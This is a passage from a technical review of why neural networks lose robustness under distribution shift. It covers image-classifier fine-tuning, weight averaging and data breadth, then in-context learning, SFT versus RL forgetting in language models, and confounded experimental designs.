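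Yang and colleagues stopped updating the shallow layers of a ResNet-18 at different epochs, from 0 to 40. The network was more robust than the baseline at every setting, and slightly more so the earlier they stopped. Stopping at epoch 0 leaves the shallow layers with their random starting weights. Resetting these layers to epoch 0 also improved robustness. If random filters do as well as early-trained ones, the benefit can't depend on robust features that emerge in the first epochs. It may come from preventing the shallow layers from fitting fine detail in clean photographs. Consistent with this, both methods made the network less sensitive to added stripes of medium and narrow width.

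The decline may also be specific to corruptions. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested networks after every epoch on newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point, and so showed no such decline. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that longer training moves a model along the line.

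### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues found that the effective robustness of pretrained networks rose to a peak during fine-tuning and then vanished on these two test sets, even while accuracy on ordinary and shifted images was still improving. Some of it survived on ObjectNet and on renditions.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how such losses can happen. Suppose a pretrained network turns an input $(x_1,x_2)$ into a single feature $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, and a last layer multiplies this feature by $v$. The correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$, so the feature is already correct and the last layer only has to learn $v=2$. The fine-tuning set contains one example, the input $(1,0)$ with label 2.

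Training only the last layer, known as linear probing, gives $v=2$ and the right answer for every input. Fine-tuning also changes $b_1$. If $v$ starts at zero, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ equal to 1 and ends at about $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$. Their product is 2, so the network gets the training example right. But $b_2$ doesn't change, because $x_2$ was zero in the training data, so the network outputs about 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1). Stopping earlier would make this error larger, since $v$ rises from zero to about 1.25.

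Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks with more weights than the data determine. If the pretrained features are good and the new inputs include directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning has a higher OOD error than linear probing at every point in training. The example above avoids this problem if $v$ starts at 2, because there is no error to correct and the weights don't change. This suggests training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

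They tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Even when the shifted data was used to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning changed the features of ordinary images slightly more than those of shifted images, as the theory predicts. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced both changes by a factor of almost 20.

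The advantage of linear probing depends on the pretrained features. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the other styles was lowest with linear probing, at 61%, and highest with full fine-tuning, at 73%. The network had been pretrained on labelled photographs, so its features may have been a poor fit for drawings. Accuracy on the other styles levelled off during training, but robustness to attacks, measured on a different dataset, peaked at about 25% after about 400 steps and then fell to about 10%.

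### Averaging the weights before and after

CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning, so developers have a working model at both ends of the process. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) average the weights of the two:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

The table shows the effect of this on the accuracy (in per cent) of a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, with $\alpha=0.5$. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the last column is the average accuracy on five shifted test sets.

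| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and reduced it on the other four shifted sets. Averaging the weights of the two models produced a model that was more accurate than either on all five. Averaging two unrelated networks would produce a useless one, but these two share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Why the averaged model outperforms both is an open question. In the simpler case where only the last layer changes, the two models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles better.

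Robustness can fall without a clear change in ordinary validation accuracy. In one comparison on a smaller CLIP model, a tenfold difference in learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but changed accuracy under distribution shift by up to 8 points.

Later results show the same loss of robustness. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model lowered average accuracy on three shifted sets from 62.6% to 60.4%, while averaging the weights raised it to 66.6%. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) instead penalises changes in the function the network computes. Its best result for another small CLIP model was 52.2% on shifted images, compared with 50.1% for the strongest competing method.

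As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, much of the harm seems to come from the shallow layers. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, fine-tuned CLIP on one of eight tasks at a time and then shrank the changes to the weights, most strongly in the first layer and not at all in the last. Accuracy on the fine-tuned task fell only from 90.5% to 90.3%. Fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on the other seven tasks from 48.3% to 38.0%, and shrinking the changes raised it back to 48.0%. Shrinking the changes in the deep layers instead gave worse results on both the fine-tuned task and the others. The experiment tested how much the model forgot other tasks, not how well it handled blurred images, but it also suggests that late changes to shallow layers do little for the training task and harm performance elsewhere.

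A broadly pretrained network can still lose robustness when it is fine-tuned. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on one small, unusual set of images and tested them on others. Models pretrained on two billion LAION images were the most robust on most of these sets before fine-tuning, but lost so much robustness that they became less robust than models pretrained on far smaller collections. Networks pretrained only on labelled images did not suffer this severe loss.

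### Regularisation, objective or data

Stopping training early, halting it in some layers and averaging weights all limit how far training can move a network, so they count as regularisation. But "under-regularised" describes this class of remedies better than it identifies a cause of the failures. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) gives some direct support for weak regularisation as a cause, since a penalty favouring simpler functions improved a vision transformer on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, though that could be a general gain in accuracy. More of the usual penalties often wasn't enough. Weight decay did not stop robust overfitting, and in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights could not match averaging. Early stopping worked against robust overfitting but not against distorted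 features.

A poor objective may explain part of the decline in the shallow layers, since the ordinary loss doesn't penalise features that change under noise. It can't explain robust overfitting, where the network was trained to resist the same attack used in the test. The network became more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones, and adding training images helped most.

Narrow data, acting through the optimiser, best explains why robustness falls during fine-tuning. In the example with two inputs, adding (0, 1) with label 2 to the training set would remove the error without changing the loss, optimiser or number of weights. The effect of adding data is less clear-cut in real networks. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet photographs back into the training data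 kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on the newer CIFAR-10 test set. Broader data helps only if it covers what fine-tuning would otherwise distort, and pretraining images may not.

For networks trained from scratch, the time course of robustness doesn't identify the cause of failures on corrupted images. Broadening the training images with AugMix left the gap in the shallow layers unchanged, which is evidence against narrow data as the cause of that gap. But AugMix excludes noise and blur by design, and Yang and colleagues did not track the shallow layers of a network trained on either.

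## Whether the three factors explain failures in language models

Drenkow and colleagues listed causes of failure in computer vision, but none of them is specific to images. A language model also learns from examples. During pretraining, it learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text from the tokens before it. Developers then usually fine-tune it on a much smaller set of tasks.

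Rewording a question is the closest text equivalent to adding fog or blur to an image, because the right answer stays the same. Researchers also test language models on unfamiliar formats, kinds of task missing from training, and problems longer or harder than those in training.

### Facts that appear in too few contexts

A model trained on a fact in only one kind of sentence may be unable to recall it in another. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested this with an artificial language, so they knew the training distribution exactly. Each sequence had 50 tokens. Two of them formed one of 100 facts, as "France" and "Paris" might in ordinary text, and the rest were filler. One of ten templates determined the positions of the fact's two tokens and how likely each filler token was to follow another. In the test, a small four-layer transformer received the first half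 of a sequence, including the fact's first token, and had to complete the rest.

Behnia and colleagues varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping the overall frequency of facts and templates about the same. Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in the templates where it had seen them. When the facts' position varied between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed badly in the others. When the position was always the same, narrow training only slightly delayed recall in the other templates, since the model could use the position to determine where the fact belonged.

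Models took longer to learn from varied data, so a short training run can make such data look harmful. After about 3,000 training steps, models trained on an intermediate number of templates per fact were best at recalling facts in unseen templates. By 16,000 steps, the models with the most varied data had overtaken those with the least varied data, which in most cases never recovered.

To find which parts of the model were responsible, they transplanted parts of a model trained on nine templates per fact into models learning from one template per fact. The embedding layer turns tokens into lists of numbers, attention combines information from different tokens, and the unembedding layer turns the result into a prediction. With either the embeddings or the attention patterns from the nine-template model, the new model put facts in the right positions and produced the right kind of filler,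 but still recalled the wrong facts. Recall improved only when they replaced the unembedding layer together with either the embeddings or the attention patterns.

A further test shows that narrow data had damaged the model's internal features. Retraining only the unembedding layer on varied data barely improved a narrowly trained model. But when the layers below came from the broadly trained model and were frozen, the model recalled facts perfectly, even though its unembedding layer was trained on narrow data. Recall got worse again when those layers were also trained on the narrow data. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning distorted pretrained image features.

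The number of parameters can't explain the difference, because the same architecture succeeded with varied data. The weights that generalise also fit the narrow data perfectly, so the narrow data didn't determine how the model would behave in new contexts. Training ended at weights that failed there.

### Learning new tasks from examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations and a fourth without one may supply the missing translation. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the space of possible tasks a model must be trained on before it can handle the rest.

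Each of their tasks was a list of ten weights, $w$. The prompt contained up to 50 inputs $x$ with their answers $y=w^\top x$, and the model had to predict the last answer. They gave every $w$ a length of 1, so the tasks lay on the surface of a sphere, and trained each model only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction. At $\phi=180°$, the training tasks cover the whole sphere.

Below about 120°, models did well on new tasks from the training region and worse outside it. At about 120° and above, they did equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost directly opposite the centre of the training region. With noise in the answers, the threshold rose to about 135°. Models with two, three and ten layers had the same threshold, so extra depth did not make up for narrow data.

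However, a region of 120° is not very narrow, since it contains about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions and 75% in three. The threshold was around 120° in both cases, so the share of tasks in training can't determine it. The range of directions seems to matter more.

Goddard and colleagues also compared the models with the best possible predictor for the training tasks. That predictor assumes that $w$ lies in the training region, so it must fail on tasks far outside. A model can generalise to the whole sphere only if its predictions do not fully depend on this assumption. The specialised models used something like it. When the prompt contained few examples, they were more accurate on tasks from their own region than ordinary least squares, which does not assume that $w$ lies in any particular region.

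Some kinds of shift show no such threshold. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed when the inputs $x$ changed, when the rule linking the examples to the answer changed, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. They suspect that the training inputs in the first case were not varied enough.

Real collections of text rarely exclude a kind of task completely, but they contain far more of some than of others. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied how quickly tasks should become rarer with distance from the typical one. For an ideal predictor with $T$ examples in the prompt, they prove that the error in identifying a task $\theta^*$ is at most of order

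$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}+\frac{\log T}{T},$$

where $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the density of the training distribution at that task. Take a task with a single parameter, ten standard deviations from the centre. The logarithm in the first term is about 51 if the training tasks follow a normal distribution. It is only about 10 if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom), which makes extreme tasks less rare.

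Transformers trained on regression tasks behaved as the theory predicts. The normal distribution gave the lowest error on tasks close to the usual ones, and the heavy-tailed distributions did better on tasks far from them. This advantage disappeared when the training set contained few distinct tasks. One reason, according to a second theorem, is that the guarantee on how well a model generalises from a limited number of tasks weakens as the tails get heavier. Broader data thus has a drawback, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues mixed image collections, and a developer with few training tasks may gain nothing from it.

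### Whether larger language models tolerate more change

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove a bound that favours larger models. It applies to a simplified transformer with one layer and linear attention, which learns regression tasks from $N$ examples in the prompt. If the distribution of tasks shifts by up to $\rho$, the worst-case error is at most

$$R_0+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

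where $R_0$ is the error without a shift, $d$ the number of inputs and $m$ the dimension of each attention head, which measures the model's capacity. Suppose a developer accepts a fixed amount of extra error and the term with $C_1$ dominates. The tolerable shift then grows with $\sqrt m$, so a model with four times the capacity tolerates twice the shift.

The growth can't continue indefinitely, because the term with $C_2$ does not shrink as $m$ grows. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ also comes from an assumption about how a model's sensitivity scales with its capacity. After ideal training, the simplified transformer computes ridge regression, whose formula doesn't contain $m$. The theorem therefore mainly shows what follows if larger models are less sensitive, rather than why they would be.

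Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 pretrained models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts contained example texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe", or film reviews labelled by sentiment, and some labels were wrong. They measured a model's tolerance as the largest share of wrong labels at which it still scored above 70%.

Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, tolerance with eight examples rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. The head dimension doubles between the first two models, which according to the theorem should raise tolerance by about 41%, but tolerance rose by 16%. Larger models were also not always more tolerant. With four examples, the model with 3 billion parameters tolerated slightly more wrong labels than the one with 7 billion (0.60 against 0.57), and a Cerebras-GPT model with 590 million parameters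 reached 0.30, while one with 1.3 billion reached 0.20. All the BLOOM and OPT models were close to zero because they could not do the task reliably even with correct labels.

Wrong labels are also a poor way to simulate a new task. At a tolerance of 0.59, most examples are mislabelled, and a model that learned the task from them would give wrong answers too. A model that still answers correctly must be relying on what it already knew about safe and unsafe texts. Zhang and colleagues call this "pseudo-robustness" in the sentiment task, and it probably affects the other task too. The results may show that larger models have more reliable prior knowledge, which is useful but different from tolerating a shift.

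### Imitation and reward when the rules change

The evidence on regularisation comes mainly from comparing two ways of fine-tuning an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The two methods tend to produce different solutions.

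In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into a calculation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows performance under the new rules in per cent, measured per game for cards and per step for navigation.

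| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The model could already navigate by "left" and "right" before this training, so SFT destroyed an existing ability. This is probably because the rule in the prompt never varied, so the model had no reason to pay attention to it, as with the corner pixel that is always red. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation. When the instructions in the training prompts varied, SFT no longer made the model depend on one wording, and adding worked reasoning helped it solve harder versions of the problems. Together, the two changes let SFT match or exceed RL. But the RL models in Chu and colleagues' experiments had also trained on a single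 rule, so narrow data can't be the whole cause.

Two later replies also question whether the usual comparison is fair. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model showed the same weak transfer to other subjects as in earlier studies. Over eight passes, scores on several other benchmarks fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting level. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Stopping early, which protects image networks against robust overfitting, would have hidden this improvement. The model did overfit when trained for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

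The gains depended on the data and the model. Training on NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems with lower-quality solutions, cut the coding score to 20.4%. Weaker models gained little from the same good solutions and mostly learned to write longer answers. Training on long solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so the same training can improve one ability outside its domain and damage another.

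Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually learns from more text than SFT. In their experiments, RL used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT used one correct solution. RL on mathematics raised a Qwen2.5 model's average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, more than SFT did. When they increased the SFT data from about 15,000 solutions to 138,000, including 98,000 with wrong final answers, SFT did about as well as RL. The larger sets covered more of the rarer solution methods, which suggests that the smaller ones were too narrow. However, the best mixture took 90% of its solutions from a model already trained with RL, so this result doesn't show that SFT could replace RL.

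### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that fine-tuning preserves other abilities to the extent that it leaves the model's answers unchanged. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

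$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

averaged over questions from the new task. Suppose the original model uses two equally correct wordings, each half of the time. If the fine-tuned model still does so, the divergence is zero. If it has learned from demonstrations that always use the first wording and now chooses it 99% of the time, the divergence is about 1.6, although its answers are no more accurate. RL rewards both wordings equally and has no reason to drop either.

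*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) explains theoretically how this can do harm. In a simple linear model, fitting the style of correct demonstrations can shift the boundary between classes and worsen predictions the model learned earlier.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science and the use of software tools. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the models' other abilities than supervised fine-tuning. To study the cause, they took a small network trained to classify handwritten digits and clothes, and trained it further to classify digits as odd or even. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much worse the network became at classifying clothes. Changes in the weights explained between 34%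 and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The researchers then worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL. RL's advantage in this case therefore came from the solution it reached, which SFT could also reach with the right data. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the correct solution closest to the original model. This is an implicit preference, like gradient descent's preference for small weights.

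Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases, and they attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own current answers. SFT does not do this, so a penalty can help it more. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), combining a weak KL penalty with data similar to the original training text reduced forgetting more than sevenfold, and the models learned the new task equally well.

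But ordinary SFT may need only better settings to preserve a model's other abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran experiments by Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues with lower learning rates and smaller batches, so that the model took more but smaller steps. In a test of tool use, the new settings lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points more on other abilities. The test has only 97 questions, so the drop amounts to about one question. On one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, SFT with the new settings matched RL and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) likewise found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than whether a model trained on its own answers did.

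These results leave open whether the KL divergence governs forgetting, since small steps may also keep it low. Tests of the link in other settings have had mixed results. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation rests on only six runs. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and found that two models almost equally far from the original retained 83% and 95% of its earlier performance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests looking inside the model instead. In a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, SFT disrupted more of the circuits behind earlier abilities than RL did, but it also learned the new task faster.

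Larger model size seems to reduce the damage from fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) first trained models of several sizes to be safe and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence grew, but they fell less in the larger models.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

A new rule for the card game changes the right answer for the same four cards, whereas fog does not change what a road sign means. Whether the new rule is a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input includes the written rule, the relationship between input and answer stays the same, so the change is a covariate shift. If the input is only the cards, that relationship has changed, so it is a different kind of shift.

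It is also hard to show that a test lies outside a language model's training distribution, because outsiders rarely know what the model was trained on. Researchers could search LAION for drawings and foggy photographs, and retrain CLIP without the drawings, but Chu and colleagues could show only that their new rules were missing from the fine-tuning data. The Llama model's pretraining data almost certainly included directions with "left" and "right", and its score of 80.8% before fine-tuning suggests that it had learned from them. Domain contamination may likewise explain success on a supposedly new format.

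The same problem affects studies of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues use a handful of benchmarks because, they note, the full set of earlier tasks is too large to measure. A model that keeps its scores on those benchmarks may still have lost an ability that nobody tested. Goddard and colleagues argue that there will always be new tasks, however large the training set. They could tell exactly which tasks were new because they had generated all the training tasks themselves, as Behnia and colleagues had generated their facts. But both groups used transformers with at most ten layers, and neither used natural language.

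## Experiments that try to separate the causes

Researchers who compare published image classifiers lack the control that Behnia and colleagues had over their artificial data. A larger network usually also gets more data, longer training and stronger augmentation, and its ordinary accuracy rises with each of them. Because these possible causes are confounded, meaning they change together, comparing the networks can't show which one made the difference.

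Confounding is probably the main reason the causes of this weakness have remained unclear since the review by Drenkow and colleagues. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) still call the principled analysis of distributional robustness an open problem.

### How size can appear to help

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, compared more than 650 published models by their average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The 100 most robust models included 54 of the 86 with over 100 million parameters, but only 13 of the 438 with fewer than 50 million. Feuer and colleagues warn that a survey of published models can't control for other differences between them, although the result looks like strong evidence that size improves robustness.

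Experiments that try to separate the causes can go wrong. Suppose someone tests 20 road-sign networks in fog, and their accuracy depends only on whether their training data were narrow or broad.

| | Narrow data | Broad data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 40% (8 networks) | 60% (2 networks) | 44% |
| Large networks | 40% (2 networks) | 60% (8 networks) | 56% |

The large networks score 12 points higher on average, but size makes no difference within either column, where the networks were trained on equally broad data. Comparing within columns gives the right answer only because the experiment includes a few small networks trained on broad data and a few large ones trained on narrow data. Without those four networks, the small networks would average 40% and the large ones 60%, and no analysis could separate the effect of size from the effect of breadth.

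Size might also matter only in combination with something else. If the large networks with broad data scored 70%, size would add ten points with broad data and none with narrow data. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as a difference between differences,

$$(A_{\text{large, broad}}-A_{\text{small, broad}})-(A_{\text{large, narrow}}-A_{\text{small, narrow}}),$$

where $A$ is accuracy in fog. Here it is ten points. Measuring it requires all four kinds of network.

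Accuracy on ordinary test data also complicates the comparison, because it usually predicts accuracy on shifted data linearly. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add snow, fog, cartoon style and other changes to pictures in gradual steps. Within one family of vision transformers, the relative corruption error fell from 0.747 for the smallest model to 0.582 for the largest. The researchers attribute this partly to the larger models' higher accuracy on ordinary data.

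A survey and a controlled experiment can lead to opposite conclusions. In Feuer and colleagues' survey, vision transformers made up less than a third of the models but 60 of the 100 most robust. But when the team trained a small transformer and a ResNet-50 on the same 120,000 images, the transformer averaged 25.6% on the shifted sets and the ResNet 42.4%. With 20 times as much data, the ResNet still led by 70.2% to 57.6%. The researchers think the transformers in the survey did well because many were newer, improved designs.

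### Changing one thing at a time

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested four rival claims about what makes a network robust: more parameters, self-attention layers (which relate distant parts of an image), varied augmentation, and pretraining on more data. They started with a ResNet-50 and usually made one change at a time. The table gives percentage error rates for the same 200 classes on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. DeepAugment, their own method, runs each training image through an image-processing network whose weights are randomly distorted.

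| Network | Ordinary photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Pretrained on ten times as many labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| With self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 |
| With AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| With adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |

Four of these networks have error rates between 6.8% and 7.1% on ordinary photographs, so comparing them roughly holds ordinary accuracy fixed. Among these four, ResNet-152 and the network trained with AugMix have error rates on renditions about four points lower than the other two. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, so the extra parameters did no visible harm here. The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap between the two error rates, at 43.5 points, but only because it does so badly on ordinary photographs.

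Pretraining on more labelled images barely reduced error on artistic renditions. Pretraining a different network on about a billion Instagram images cut its error on them from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has many such images, so the network had probably seen the style before. That explanation fits the later experiments in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from the training data.

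Which methods helped depended on the kind of shift. Larger networks, self-attention, augmentation and pretraining all helped on ImageNet-C and on 1,000 photographs with real blur. On pictures of clothes with altered viewpoint, zoom or occlusion, none of these methods helped much beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks on North American street photographs of shop fronts and tested them on French ones. The error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and with AugMix it rose from 26.6% to 55.4%. They tested only augmentation on this dataset because they could keep each copy of it for just 30 days.

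The experiments separate the effect of model size from the effects of augmentation and pretraining better than a survey can. But they can't show whether size would matter more with narrower data or a stronger penalty, because none of them changed size together with either one. The only combination in the table is of two augmentations.

### Nineteen methods and three kinds of shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, with five random seeds per setting. They describe an image $x$ by attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, such as shape and colour, one of which is the label. The distribution of the data is then

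$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\,p(x\mid y^{1:K}).$$

In their framework, a shift changes only how often each combination of attributes occurs, so a red heart, for example, looks the same. If the task is to recognise shapes, most hearts in the training data can be red (a spurious correlation), or the data can contain few red shapes (low-data drift) or none (an unseen data shift). In the test data, all combinations are equally common. The researchers can therefore narrow a training set in one specific way.

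No method was best everywhere. CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different value of an attribute, was the most reliable remedy for spurious correlations. Pretraining on ImageNet was the most reliable for low-data drift. When an attribute value was missing from training, pretraining worked best on the artificial datasets but not on tissue slides or wildlife photographs. Random colour changes harmed performance on the slides but were essential on two artificial datasets of coloured objects.

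The effect of missing data also depended on the task. On one artificial dataset, all 19 methods named the colours of unfamiliar shapes perfectly but had trouble naming shapes in unfamiliar colours. Narrow data evidently do more harm when they leave out an attribute that the network would otherwise use. This agrees with Marty and colleagues' finding that networks learn colour more readily than shape.

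Wiles and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With less data, standard augmentations did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation kept their advantage. This directly tests whether a remedy's effect depends on the amount of data. But the study aimed to compare remedies and did not test combinations of network size and weight penalties, so it provides little evidence about how much each of Drenkow and colleagues' three factors contributes to the failure.

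### Size and data varied together

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) came closest to a crossed experiment on scale in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They noted that no principled study had separated the different kinds of scale. They trained a ResNet-50 and a deeper network three times as wide on subsets of ImageNet-21K, from about one million images to all 13 million. For each amount of data, they varied training length from 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. They then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet and tested it on several shifted datasets.

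The larger network made 5 to 20% fewer errors in relative terms, and its advantage generally grew with more data and longer training. But when the longest training run used only part of the 13 million images, the larger network could make more errors. Djolonga and colleagues suspect overfitting. The effect was far weaker on JFT, a much larger collection.

Size thus interacts with the amount of data and the length of training. But Djolonga and colleagues varied the number of training images, which is different from their variety. They also let ordinary accuracy vary, so some of the improvement may be what higher ordinary accuracy usually brings. Taori and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 trained on 300 times as much data as standard ImageNet models had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, which is practically none. Cutting the number of ImageNet classes in training from 1,000 to as few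 as 125 didn't change effective robustness either.

Feuer and colleagues built JANuS to separate the effects of data quantity and variety. It is a set of labelled and captioned images covering 100 ImageNet classes, drawn from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. They trained over 25 models, changing one aspect of training at a time. The table shows results for ResNet-50 in per cent. The last column averages accuracy on ImageNetV2, sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A.

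| Training images | Approximate number | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same with OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| The same with LAION instead | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet-21K and ImageNet | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

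From the second row to the fourth, shifted accuracy rises by more than 14 points while ordinary accuracy stays within 0.7 points, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the rise. JANuS gives 15 points more shifted accuracy than the full ImageNet, even though its ordinary accuracy is almost five points lower. The total number of images can't explain this difference, since the two sets are about the same size.

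This is good evidence that the choice of training images matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. JANuS concentrates on the 100 classes in the test, so it has about ten times as many images of each as ImageNet does. Its web images probably also include sketches and renditions, which make up two of the four test sets. A cleaner comparison would use the same number of images per class in both training sets and remove those styles from both.

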